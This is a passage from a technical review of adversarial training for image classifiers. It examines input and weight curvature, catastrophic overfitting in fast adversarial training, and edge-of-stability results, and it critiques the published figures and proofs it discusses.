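| L∞ noise | 16/255 | 99.89 | 99.91 | −0.02 |
| L∞ attack | 51/255 | 97.84 | 98.53 | −0.70 |
| L∞ attack | 76.5/255 | 95.40 | 96.64 | −1.24 |

Nearly all the gaps are negative: test accuracy is higher than training accuracy in 23 of the 25 settings that the paper reports, equal to two decimal places in one, and lower in one (by 0.02 points, for L∞ attacks at 12/255). Yamada and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, since they chose when to stop by robust accuracy on the test set, and they emphasise that the *absolute value* of the gap increases with $\varepsilon$. But a larger negative gap is not evidence of worse generalisation, because it means that the model does better on new images than on its training images by a wider margin. Taken at face value, the signs would imply that the sharpest models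 generalise best.

Most of the differences are also tiny. The MNIST test set contains 2,115 images of these two digits, so one image changes the accuracy by 0.05 points. Ordinary training has a test accuracy of 99.95% in the L2 results and 99.91% in the L∞ results, a difference of one image. Only the gaps at the two largest L∞ bounds are clearly bigger than this, and Yamada and colleagues did not train on noise at those sizes.

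Accuracy on noisy test images does not measure resistance to attacks either, so the tables cannot be used to rank the two kinds of training by robustness. They do show that this task is too easy to be a useful test of whether sharpness harms generalisation, because a linear model with 784 inputs and more than 12,000 training images has little opportunity to overfit. The paper's models with a substantial positive gap are ResNet-18 networks, and none of the formulas above is exact for them.

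## Measurements in networks: curvature with respect to the input

The exact formulas apply only to linear models, so researchers have to estimate curvature numerically for deep networks. They agree that successful adversarial training makes the loss much flatter around each image. Adversarial training with too weak an attack can instead make the loss extremely curved.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

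In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) started with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then trained it on adversarial images for 20 more epochs (10 on SVHN) and compared the input curvature before and after. They made these images with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest shift in the input that changes the predicted class. Starting from a trained network let them separate the effect of the adversarial images from the other effects of a full training run.

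The input Hessian $H$ of a CIFAR-10 network has more than nine million entries, so they worked with its products with vectors instead. Multiplying $H$ by a direction $z$ gives the rate at which the gradient changes along $z$:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

They deliberately kept the step $h$ finite to measure how much the gradient changes across a neighbourhood of the image. An infinitesimal step would miss the kinks of a ReLU network.

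On both data sets, the eigenvalues, averaged over 100 random test images, fell sharply after adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show the fall only in plots, so there is no exact ratio to quote. The plots also show that only a few of the 3072 eigenvalues are large.

The reported average overlap (absolute cosine) between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. In logistic regression this overlap is exactly 1, because the score is linear and all the curvature comes from the loss function. The rise to 0.90 therefore suggests that the network's scores had become closer to linear around each image.

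### Why simple attacks work almost as well on the robust network

Because FGSM treats the loss as linear, the direction it chooses at the clean image is soon out of date if the gradient changes quickly, and an attack that recomputes the gradient does much better. On a nearly linear loss, further steps add little. The CIFAR-10 accuracies that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured at $\varepsilon = 4/255$ fit this account:

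| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

When the attack changes from FGSM to 20-step PGD, the ordinary network loses nearly all its remaining accuracy, but the robust one loses only 4.1 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, since the robust network is harder to fool but the cruder attack, FGSM, is nearly as effective against it as PGD.

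### Penalising curvature directly

Flatter loss might be the reason for the robustness or only a side effect of it. To connect the two, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes, $g$ the gradient and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. If $\nu$ is positive, the shortest shift that changes the prediction has length at least

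$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right),$$

and exactly this length if the gradient points along the most curved direction. With $\|g\|_2 = c = 1$, the length is close to 1 when $\nu$ is close to zero, 0.5 when $\nu = 4$ and 0.25 when $\nu = 24$. Lower curvature therefore helps if the gradient stays the same, though a smaller gradient helps as well.

They then trained networks to have low curvature without using adversarial training. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds a multiple of

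$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2$$

to the loss, where $z$ is the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. They chose this direction because the gradient tends to point where curvature is high. Twenty epochs of CURE, again starting from an ordinary network, gave these CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

| Network and accuracy | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
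|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE thus reached 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. It also produced a curvature profile very similar to adversarial training's. To check that the penalty had not merely hidden the gradient from attackers, they ran PGD for 100 steps on the larger network, which lowered accuracy only to 41.1%. An attack that uses no gradients left accuracy at 44.5%.

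Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature causes the robustness. Their experiment shows that the CURE penalty produces robustness, but not that lower curvature alone is responsible. Halving a network's gradients everywhere would also cut the penalty to a quarter, and would make the network less sensitive to attacks because its slope is smaller. The paper does not report how the gradient's length changed.

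Mustafa and colleagues later penalised both the gradients and the Hessians of the differences between class scores. At every training step, they use ten iterations to search for the most curved direction, then reduce the curvature there. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this improved robustness more than penalising the gradient alone. It was still worse than adversarial training against attacks up to size 4.0, and they did not test it on larger images.

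### Local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced the Hessian with a measure that covers the whole cube. Their local linearity measure is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere within the bound:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top g\big| .$$

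A large $\gamma$ means that the loss is far from linear, despite the measure's name. They tracked it on the CIFAR-10 training images at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ while training wide networks with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was of the order of 10, which is large compared with the loss of 2.3 from guessing at random among ten classes. With four or more steps, it was of the order of 0.1. Under their strongest attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, while those trained with 4, 8 and 16 steps reached about 46%.

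By the definition of $\gamma$, no shift within the bound can change the loss by more than $|\delta^\top g| + \gamma$. Qin and colleagues therefore add both terms to the clean loss, a method they call local linearity regularisation (LLR). The term $\gamma$ can be enough by itself. For squared error they show that, apart from an approximation error,

$$|\delta^\top g| \le 2\sqrt{2L\gamma},$$

so a small loss and a small $\gamma$ together force the slope to be small. This is another reason why experiments with curvature penalties cannot easily separate curvature from slope. Trained with $\gamma$ alone and a two-step search, a network kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training.

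They also retested adversarial training and CURE on CIFAR-10 with three attacks of increasing strength. All the networks here use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU:

| Training (Wide-ResNet-28-8) | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

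From the weakest attack to the strongest, accuracy falls by 8 points with adversarial training and by about 3 with the other two methods. The claim that simple attacks nearly suffice therefore holds less well for adversarial training at this larger bound. Qin and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained network still has some gradient obfuscation, where an irregular loss surface keeps gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples that exist.

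On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, LLR with a two-step search reached 47.0% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, compared with 39.7% for 30-step adversarial training, and took about a fifth of the time. At $\varepsilon = 16/255$, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, but LLR's clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

### The missing figure for noise training

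These studies compare adversarial training with ordinary training and with explicit penalties, but not with training on random noise. The input curvatures they report for adversarial training therefore have no counterpart for a network trained with Gaussian noise of a stated size.

The measured overlap allows a rough estimate of the difference between adversarial and random shifts. For a shift of given length, the most curved direction contributes to the second-order change in the loss in proportion to the shift's squared overlap with that direction. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the squared overlap is at least $0.43^2$, or about 0.18, for a shift along the gradient, and $1/3072$ on average for a random shift. The adversarial shift is therefore about 570 times as sensitive to the largest eigenvalue, and noise would have to be about 24 times as long to match it. For an L2 attack of length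 0.5, the matching Gaussian noise has $\sigma \approx 0.21$ in each pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale, which is probably too large for the quadratic approximation to be reliable. At equal length, noise training should reduce the largest eigenvalue far less than adversarial training does.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM resisted FGSM but failed against PGD. This can happen when the loss curves so that the gradient at the clean image points to a corner of the perturbation cube where the loss is low, while the loss stays high elsewhere in the cube. In 2020, Wong and colleagues gave the name *catastrophic overfitting* to a sudden change to this curved surface during training.

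Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. The researchers measured linearity by *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly shifted copy within the cube. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the clean image then gave almost no information about the gradient nearby.

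The same failure occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters, where they could find the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. On a clean image most of its ReLU units were off, but a small random shift switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

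Wong and colleagues proposed a remedy that starts each FGSM step from a random point in the cube and clips the result back into it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this raises the largest $\varepsilon$ at which training works only from $6/255$ to $9/255$. They argue that it helps by shortening the average shift, which reduces the effect of curvature, and not through randomness itself. With the random start and clipping, the average shift is about that of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, plain FGSM with this shorter step reached 45.4% robust accuracy when they stopped training early, close to the 45.6% with a random start. With the full step it reached 36.4%.

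Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises low gradient alignment. Unlike CURE's penalty, this one depends only on the gradient's direction, so shrinking the gradient does not by itself reduce it. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 even at $\varepsilon = 32/255$, but made training about three times slower. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also prevents catastrophic overfitting by penalising departures from linearity. However, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that, in a simple network, high local linearity may be sufficient to avoid catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary.

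### Combining noise with a one-step attack

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, made the noise larger instead of shortening the shift. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to $k = 2\varepsilon$ to every pixel value, then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image without clipping the result back into the cube. The total shift is about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's, yet the method avoided catastrophic overfitting in nearly all their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. In a few settings, they had to increase the noise further or shorten the FGSM step.

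The length of the shift therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Removing the noise and lengthening the FGSM step gave zero robust accuracy. The balance between noise and step also mattered. With $k = \varepsilon$, a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ gave 49.7% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, but a step of $1.5\varepsilon$ gave zero. Strong noise allows a longer step, which is compatible with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's result that training can succeed without noise if the step is short enough.

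De Jorge and colleagues also measured the average length of the input gradient on the test set. It rose by several orders of magnitude after catastrophic overfitting, both for plain FGSM and for FGSM with a random start and clipping, but stayed low for N-FGSM and ten-step PGD. These results are evidence about noise combined with an attack. Noise without the FGSM step gave no significant robustness to larger attacks. N-FGSM matched or exceeded the robust accuracy of GradAlign with a third of the computation, but remained below ten-step PGD, and the gap grew with $\varepsilon$.

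It is less clear why the noise helps. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that it smooths the loss, and cite Bishop's link between noise and regularisation. But the trace penalty alone probably does not explain the benefit. After catastrophic overfitting, the loss rises and then falls along the gradient direction, so it has negative curvature there, which lowers the trace. Alternatively, the noise may help because each FGSM step now starts from a different point, which makes it harder for the network to learn one harmless corner for each image.

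The ImageNet results are inconsistent. At $\varepsilon = 6/255$, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM with a random start fail after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with robust accuracies of 0.08% for plain FGSM, 16.5% with a random start and 17.1% for N-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with several random seeds because of the computation required, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

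Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses curvature to explain catastrophic overfitting but adds other factors. *SORA* (2026) argues that catastrophic overfitting requires high curvature along the gradient, since otherwise the loss would keep rising in that direction. Its method estimates this curvature during training and adapts the step size so that the attack does not overshoot. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that when catastrophic overfitting occurs, a network almost completely loses the features it had learned to share between classes.

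*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, where a network responds to a trigger pattern in the input. In its experiments, L2 regularisation did not prevent the loss of robustness late in training, and limiting the size of the weights helped only partly and made training unstable. Penalising the overall size of the weights therefore does not replace controlling how the loss behaves around each input.

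### Flatter in the inputs, sharper in the weights

In *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured the curvature of the loss with respect to both the inputs and the weights of the same networks. Their classifiers distinguish jets of particles produced by a decaying Higgs boson (the signal) from other jets (the background). They compared ordinary training, FGSM, PGD and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which shifts the weights rather than the inputs in the direction that raises the loss. They did not train on random noise. The table gives the largest Hessian eigenvalues for networks trained and tested on data from Pythia, a program that simulates particle collisions.

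| Training | Inputs, signal | Inputs, background | Weights, signal | Weights, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| FGSM | 0.17 | 0.024 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

PGD training cut the input eigenvalue for signal jets by a factor of 15. SAM cut the weight eigenvalue to about a third and left the input eigenvalue for signal jets almost unchanged. Rothen and colleagues conclude that sharpness in the two spaces is "visibly not correlated". Their figures suggest that adversarial training moves the two in opposite directions, because the weight eigenvalue for signal jets more than doubled. They repeated the measurement with a second simulator, Herwig, in every combination of training and test data. The average weight eigenvalue was higher after FGSM and PGD training in all eight comparisons,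 although one increase was within the uncertainty.

The weight figures cover only the last layer, which has 33 of the network's 88,001 parameters, and the input figures cover only the first five of 40 particles in each jet. The last layer acts as a logistic regression on the activations below it, so with the usual logistic loss, less confident predictions would make the loss sharper with respect to that layer's weights even if the activations stayed the same. The result may therefore not hold for the full weight Hessian.

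Rothen and colleagues also tested how well a network trained on one simulator's data works on the other's. They measured performance by the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, and expressed each improvement as a share of the gap between the ordinary network and one trained on the target simulator. PGD closed 46% of the gap from Pythia to Herwig and 76% in the other direction, while SAM closed 44% and 20%. They take this as support for the idea that flatter minima generalise better. But PGD helped even though the last layer became sharper, and SAM helped with little consistent change in input curvature, so neither flatness in the weights nor flatness in the input alone can account for both improvements. Part of PGD's advantage on Pythia data may come from a stronger dependence on jet mass, which separates signal from background more clearly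 in Pythia than in Herwig.

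## Measurements in networks: sharpness with respect to the weights

Rothen and colleagues found that adversarial training sharpened the loss in the last layer of a small network. Most studies of whole networks also find that adversarial training makes the loss sharper with respect to the weights. In a recent one, however, sharpness rises at first and then falls well below the level that ordinary training reaches.

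### Early measurements

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (2019), Prabhu, Yap and colleagues compared loss plots and found that adversarially trained networks had a sharper loss than ordinary ones. The plots used filter normalisation, so a simple rescaling of the layers cannot account for the difference.

Liu and colleagues gave a reason to expect trouble, which concerns how smoothly the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose that at any fixed input, moving the weights by a distance $h$ changes the weight gradient by at most $Ah$. Suppose also that at any fixed weights, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the weight gradient by at most $Br$. For two nearby settings of the weights, the worst-case inputs may lie on opposite sides of the allowed ball, $2\varepsilon$ apart. The gradient of the adversarial loss can therefore change by as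 much as

$$A h + 2\varepsilon B .$$

The second term does not shrink as $h$ goes to zero, so the gradient can jump. Ordinary training and noise training have only the $Ah$ term.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that large jumps occur in practice. The fixed-example Hessian doesn't capture any that do occur. Liu and colleagues still found signs of sharpening with that Hessian: networks trained with a larger $\varepsilon$ ended at sharper minima.

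Yamada and colleagues extended their logistic regression experiments to ResNet-18. They trained against L∞ attacks of size $\varepsilon$ up to 16/255, using 7 PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the filter-normalised plots of the loss became steeper as $\varepsilon$ grew. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy under attacks of the size used in its training.

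| $\varepsilon$ | CIFAR-10 training | CIFAR-10 test | Gap | SVHN training | SVHN test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.00 | 93.89 | 5.11 | 100.00 | 96.13 | 3.87 |
| 4/255 | 81.90 | 69.73 | 12.17 | 83.53 | 73.51 | 10.01 |
| 8/255 | 63.81 | 50.98 | 12.83 | 70.96 | 51.82 | 19.14 |
| 12/255 | 50.83 | 36.69 | 14.14 | 64.58 | 36.93 | 27.65 |
| 16/255 | 47.56 | 25.61 | 21.95 | 60.93 | 29.59 | 31.34 |

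Unlike the gaps in logistic regression, these are positive and large. But the rising gap reflects harder tests as well as different weights, because each row uses a different test. The network in the top row is tested without an attack, and the one in the bottom row with an attack of 16/255. If all five networks were tested with an attack of 8/255, the ordinary one would probably have the smallest gap, because it would misclassify nearly every image in both sets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 0.0% test accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 under that attack.

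The gap also rises unevenly on CIFAR-10. It grows by 7.1 points between the first two rows and by 7.8 between the last two, but by only 2.0 in between, where $\varepsilon$ triples.

The loss plots have a similar problem, because the curves differ in their weights, in the attack used to compute the loss, and in how far the adversarial inputs can move as the weights are perturbed. The logistic regression formulas show that a stronger attack can sharpen the loss even when the weights are the same. The ResNet-18 plots therefore don't show how much of a difference in sharpness comes from the attack and how much comes from the weights that training found.

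Yamada and colleagues directly compared adversarial and random shifts only in logistic regression on two digits. They did not train ResNet-18 on random noise.

### Sharpness during a training run

A single measurement after training cannot show when the sharpening happens. Xu and Zhang measured the Hessian at every epoch in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (first posted in 2024 and since revised). They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against 10-step PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50.

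They found the 20 largest eigenvalues by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. They held the adversarial inputs fixed. For the network with ordinary training, they used the Hessian of the clean loss.

The leading eigenvalues of the adversarially trained network stayed small until the first cut in the step size. They then rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, and kept rising after the second cut. Under ordinary training, the eigenvalues also rose after the first cut, but after the second they fell suddenly to nearly zero and stayed there.

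Part of the explanation for the rise is that a smaller step size tolerates more curvature. Xu and Zhang used momentum, which adds a fraction $\kappa$ of the previous step to each new one. On a quadratic loss, such training is stable only if every eigenvalue stays below

$$\frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With their $\kappa = 0.9$, this ceiling is 38 at the first step size, 380 at the second and 3,800 at the third. Each cut allows the weights to enter regions ten times as sharp as before.

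A higher ceiling allows sharpening but does not force it, since ordinary training had the same ceilings and ended with hardly any curvature. Xu and Zhang connect that collapse to double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again, and to mini-batch noise, which tends to favour flat regions. The cross-entropy loss may provide a simpler explanation. Once a network classifies an example correctly with near certainty, the gradient and curvature of the loss with respect to the network's scores both approach zero, and the weight Hessian usually shrinks with them. The ordinary network reached a very low clean loss, but fitting attacked images is much harder. In the experiments of Yamada and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained at the same $\varepsilon$ classified only 64% of its attacked training images correctly.

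The contrast late in training may arise because one network has fitted its training loss and the other has not. Measuring both networks on the clean loss, or comparing them at equal training loss, would help to test this. Xu and Zhang report each network's sharpness only for the loss it was trained on.

Their additional experiments are consistent with this explanation. The eigenvalues were larger for larger $\varepsilon$, larger on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) than on CIFAR-10, and smaller on SVHN. Xu and Zhang suggest that harder data leave more training images close to the decision boundary, which keeps the loss sharp for longer. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method that also trains against harmful changes to the weights, made the eigenvalues grow more slowly.

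### Does a low adversarial loss require sharp weights?

Xu and Zhang also offer a mathematical reason for the large eigenvalues. In Proposition 5.1, which the current version keeps, they state that a sufficiently low adversarial loss requires large leading Hessian eigenvalues. Their proof starts from the first-order penalty for an L2 attack, $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the input.

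Let $C$ be the cross-derivative matrix, which describes how $g$ changes when the weights change. If the weights move in a direction $v$, the curvature that the added term contributes is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\|g\|_2}\Big(\|Cv\|_2^2 - (\hat g^\top C v)^2\Big) + \varepsilon\,\hat g^\top g''_v ,$$

where $\hat g = g/\|g\|_2$ and $g''_v$ is the second derivative of $g$ along $v$. The proof keeps $\varepsilon\|Cv\|_2^2/\|g\|_2$ and treats everything else as negligible.

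The argument then has two steps. First, a low adversarial loss requires small input gradients, and $\|g\|_2$ is in the denominator, so shrinking it increases the curvature. Second, near a good fit, $C$ is approximately a product of two vectors, the gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights and to the input. Xu and Zhang argue that adversarial training aligns these gradients across examples, because robust features occupy only a few directions. The contributions from different examples then add up in the same directions of weight space, which makes a few eigenvalues large.

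However, the terms that the proof drops are not generally negligible. In a network with a single output, the input gradient of the loss is a multiple of the input gradient of the output, and so is the leading part of $Cv$. The two squares in the formula then cancel, so the subtracted term removes exactly the contribution the argument depends on. With several outputs, the cancellation may be incomplete, but the proof doesn't show how much of the contribution remains.

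The term that the proof keeps also cannot explain the eigenvalues in the experiments. Xu and Zhang measured the Hessian with the adversarial inputs held fixed as the weights move. In that case the terms containing $C$, including the one the proof keeps, disappear from the curvature, and only $\varepsilon\,\hat g^\top g''_v$, which the proof discards, is left.

The experiments also used L∞ attacks, for which the formula in the proof contains the cross-derivative term only for input coordinates where the gradient is exactly zero. At almost all settings of the weights there are no such coordinates, so the term vanishes, as the moving-attack term does for L∞ attacks on linear models.

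The conclusion may still be right for another reason. In logistic regression, the discarded term $\varepsilon\,\hat g^\top g''_v$ can be negative in some directions, but in directions perpendicular to the weights it never lowers the curvature on a correctly classified example and usually raises it, because the attack makes the model less certain. However, this argument compares the adversarial and clean losses at the same weights, so it does not show that every set of weights with a low adversarial loss is sharp.

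### The edge of stability

The evidence against sharpening comes from work on a pattern called the *edge of stability*. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent without momentum multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $\eta = 0.01$, a curvature of 150 gives a factor of $-0.5$, so the weights overshoot the minimum but still approach it. A curvature of 250 gives $-1.5$, so the weights move further away at every step. Gradient descent diverges when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 here.

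In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that in ordinary full-batch training, where every step uses the whole training set, sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers around that value. Instead of diverging, the loss oscillates but keeps falling over longer periods. Damian and colleagues later described a mechanism in which growing oscillations along the steepest direction push the weights towards regions where the loss is less steep.

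Feng and Paudice repeated such experiments with adversarial training. They used full-batch gradient descent on a subset of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images in four classes, and chose squared error because it shows the edge of stability most clearly in ordinary training. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, each with fewer than 0.9 million weights. The attacks were weaker than usual, with L∞ bounds of 2/255 to 4/255 and L2 bounds of 28/255 to 112/255.

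In ordinary training, sharpness rose and then oscillated around $2/\eta$ in every case except the fully connected network at the smallest step size, 0.005. Under adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then began to oscillate with a downward trend that took it well below $2/\eta$. The adversarial loss started to oscillate at the same time and continued to fall.

The pattern was the same with FGSM and PGD, and with L2 and L∞ attacks. It also appeared on SVHN and with subsets of 600 and 800 images. These experiments do not show whether the networks with declining sharpness were more robust to stronger attacks, because robustness was not their aim.

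Feng and Paudice recomputed the direction of greatest curvature only every 100 steps and used the most recent one in between. The curvature along an outdated direction cannot exceed the true maximum, so the intermediate values may be too low. This is unlikely to have produced the downward trend, because a long decline would also appear in the values at the steps where they recomputed the direction.

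### A two-parameter example

To explain the decline, Feng and Paudice adapted a small model that Ahn and colleagues had used to study the edge of stability. The model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $b(a+z)$ for an input $z$. The training set is a single example with input 0 and target 0. The loss is the Huber loss, which is $s^2/2$ for an error $s$ of size at most 1 and $|s| - \tfrac12$ for a larger one.

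Without an attack, the prediction is $ab$, so the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. Training starts with $b^2 - a^2$ slightly larger than $2/\eta$, and $a$ soon comes close to zero. In the quadratic part of the loss, each step multiplies $a$ by $1 - \eta b^2$. While $b^2$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the oscillations in $a$ grow, and each one lowers $b$ slightly. Once $b^2$ falls just below $2/\eta$, $a$ converges to zero and $b$ stops changing. The sharpness at a point where $a = 0$ is $b^2$. Ahn and colleagues proved that the limiting sharpness lies between $2/\eta - O(1)$ and $2/\eta$.

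An attack can move the input by up to $\varepsilon$, which makes the largest possible error $(|a|+\varepsilon)|b|$. Setting $a$ to zero no longer removes the loss, and only $b = 0$ does. In the quadratic part, each step now multiplies $b$ by

$$1 - \eta(|a|+\varepsilon)^2 ,$$

so $b$ keeps shrinking even when $a$ is close to zero. At the limit, the sharpness is $(|a|+\varepsilon)^2$. This could be large, because every point with $b = 0$ is a minimum whatever the value of $a$. Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent nevertheless ends with $|a|$ of order $\sqrt\eta$ at most, which gives a limiting sharpness of

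$$O(\eta + \varepsilon^2)$$

instead of a value near $2/\eta$. The result holds for a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ and a small enough step size, provided that the weights never land exactly on a kink in the loss.

The proposition uses the full adversarial Hessian, while the network experiments use the fixed-example one. The two are equal here except where $a$ crosses zero, because the worst shift is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $a$, which changes only at such crossings.

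The decline can be very slow. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $a$ close to zero, each step multiplies $b$ by about 0.9999, so $b$ takes about 7,000 steps to halve.

The example is also unusual because the best robust predictor ignores its input. A classifier needs its input to tell classes apart, so the weights that carry the input cannot all shrink to zero. Feng and Paudice leave a general explanation of the decline in networks to future work.

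### What random noise does in the same example

Feng and Paudice attribute the difference from ordinary training mainly to the min-max structure of adversarial training. But their example doesn't need an adversary. Suppose that the input receives random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. In the quadratic part of the loss, the average over the noise is

$$\tfrac12\,(a^2+\sigma^2)\,b^2 .$$

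This too is zero only at $b = 0$. Each step of gradient descent on the average loss multiplies $b$ by $1 - \eta(a^2+\sigma^2)$, so $b$ again goes to zero. The sharpness ends at $a^2 + \sigma^2$, which is far below $2/\eta$ if both $a$ and $\sigma$ are small.

With one input coordinate, noise and attack therefore have nearly the same effect, but in higher dimensions the noise acts much more slowly. If the input has $d$ coordinates and the model responds to only one direction, noise with the same typical length as the attack has variance $\varepsilon^2/d$ along that direction. When $a$ is close to zero, $b$ then shrinks $d$ times more slowly than under attack. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and the settings above, halving $b$ would take about 21 million steps. In any run of practical length, noise training would therefore look like ordinary training, although its limit is different.

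Feng and Paudice tested random perturbations in a network to see whether a changing loss could by itself cause the decline in sharpness. Adversarial inputs change at every step, so the loss whose sharpness they report changes too. They replaced the attack with small random perturbations of the training data, drawn anew at each step, and the resulting sharpness curve resembled that of ordinary training.

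For the control, they describe training a convolutional network in the ordinary way, without the noise, and computing the sharpness of a randomly perturbed loss along its training path. They do not give the size or distribution of the noise in their account of the experiments or in the appendix on experimental details.

The result is unsurprising because ordinary training keeps the clean sharpness near $2/\eta$, and small random changes to the images barely alter the Hessian at the same weights. The control shows that sharpness need not decline when the loss changes from step to step, but it provides no evidence about the weights that noise training would find. To get that evidence, one would have to train a second network on noise of a stated size and measure its sharpness on the same losses as the adversarially trained one.

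### Why the studies disagree

Xu and Zhang, and Feng and Paudice, both report the largest eigenvalue of the fixed-example Hessian, computed on the loss each network was trained on. The choice of Hessian therefore can't explain why sharpness rises late in adversarial training in one study and falls in the other. The table lists the main differences between their experiments and the variations either study tried.

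| | Xu and Zhang | Feng and Paudice | Variations tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step uses | 128 images, with momentum | all images, without momentum | batches of 64 and 256 |
| Step size | cut twice, by a factor of 10 | constant | other schedules with cuts; other constant values |
| Loss | cross-entropy | squared error | no exchange of the two |
| Training data | CIFAR-10, ten classes | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, four classes | other data sets; 600 and 800 images |
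| Main attack | PGD, L∞, 8/255 | FGSM, L∞, 2/255 to 4/255 | L∞ from 2/255 to 12/255; PGD; L2 |
| Network | ResNet-18 variant | four small networks | a larger residual network |

Both studies compare sharpness under adversarial training with sharpness under ordinary training, which depends on the loss function. With squared error, the sharpness remains positive even when the network fits its data perfectly, because it depends on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. It can therefore stay near $2/\eta$ during ordinary training. With cross-entropy, it usually falls toward zero as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. The baseline therefore ends near $2/\eta$ in one study and near zero in the other, so the same sharpness under adversarial training could look low in the first and high in the second. Neither study has trained its networks with the other's loss.

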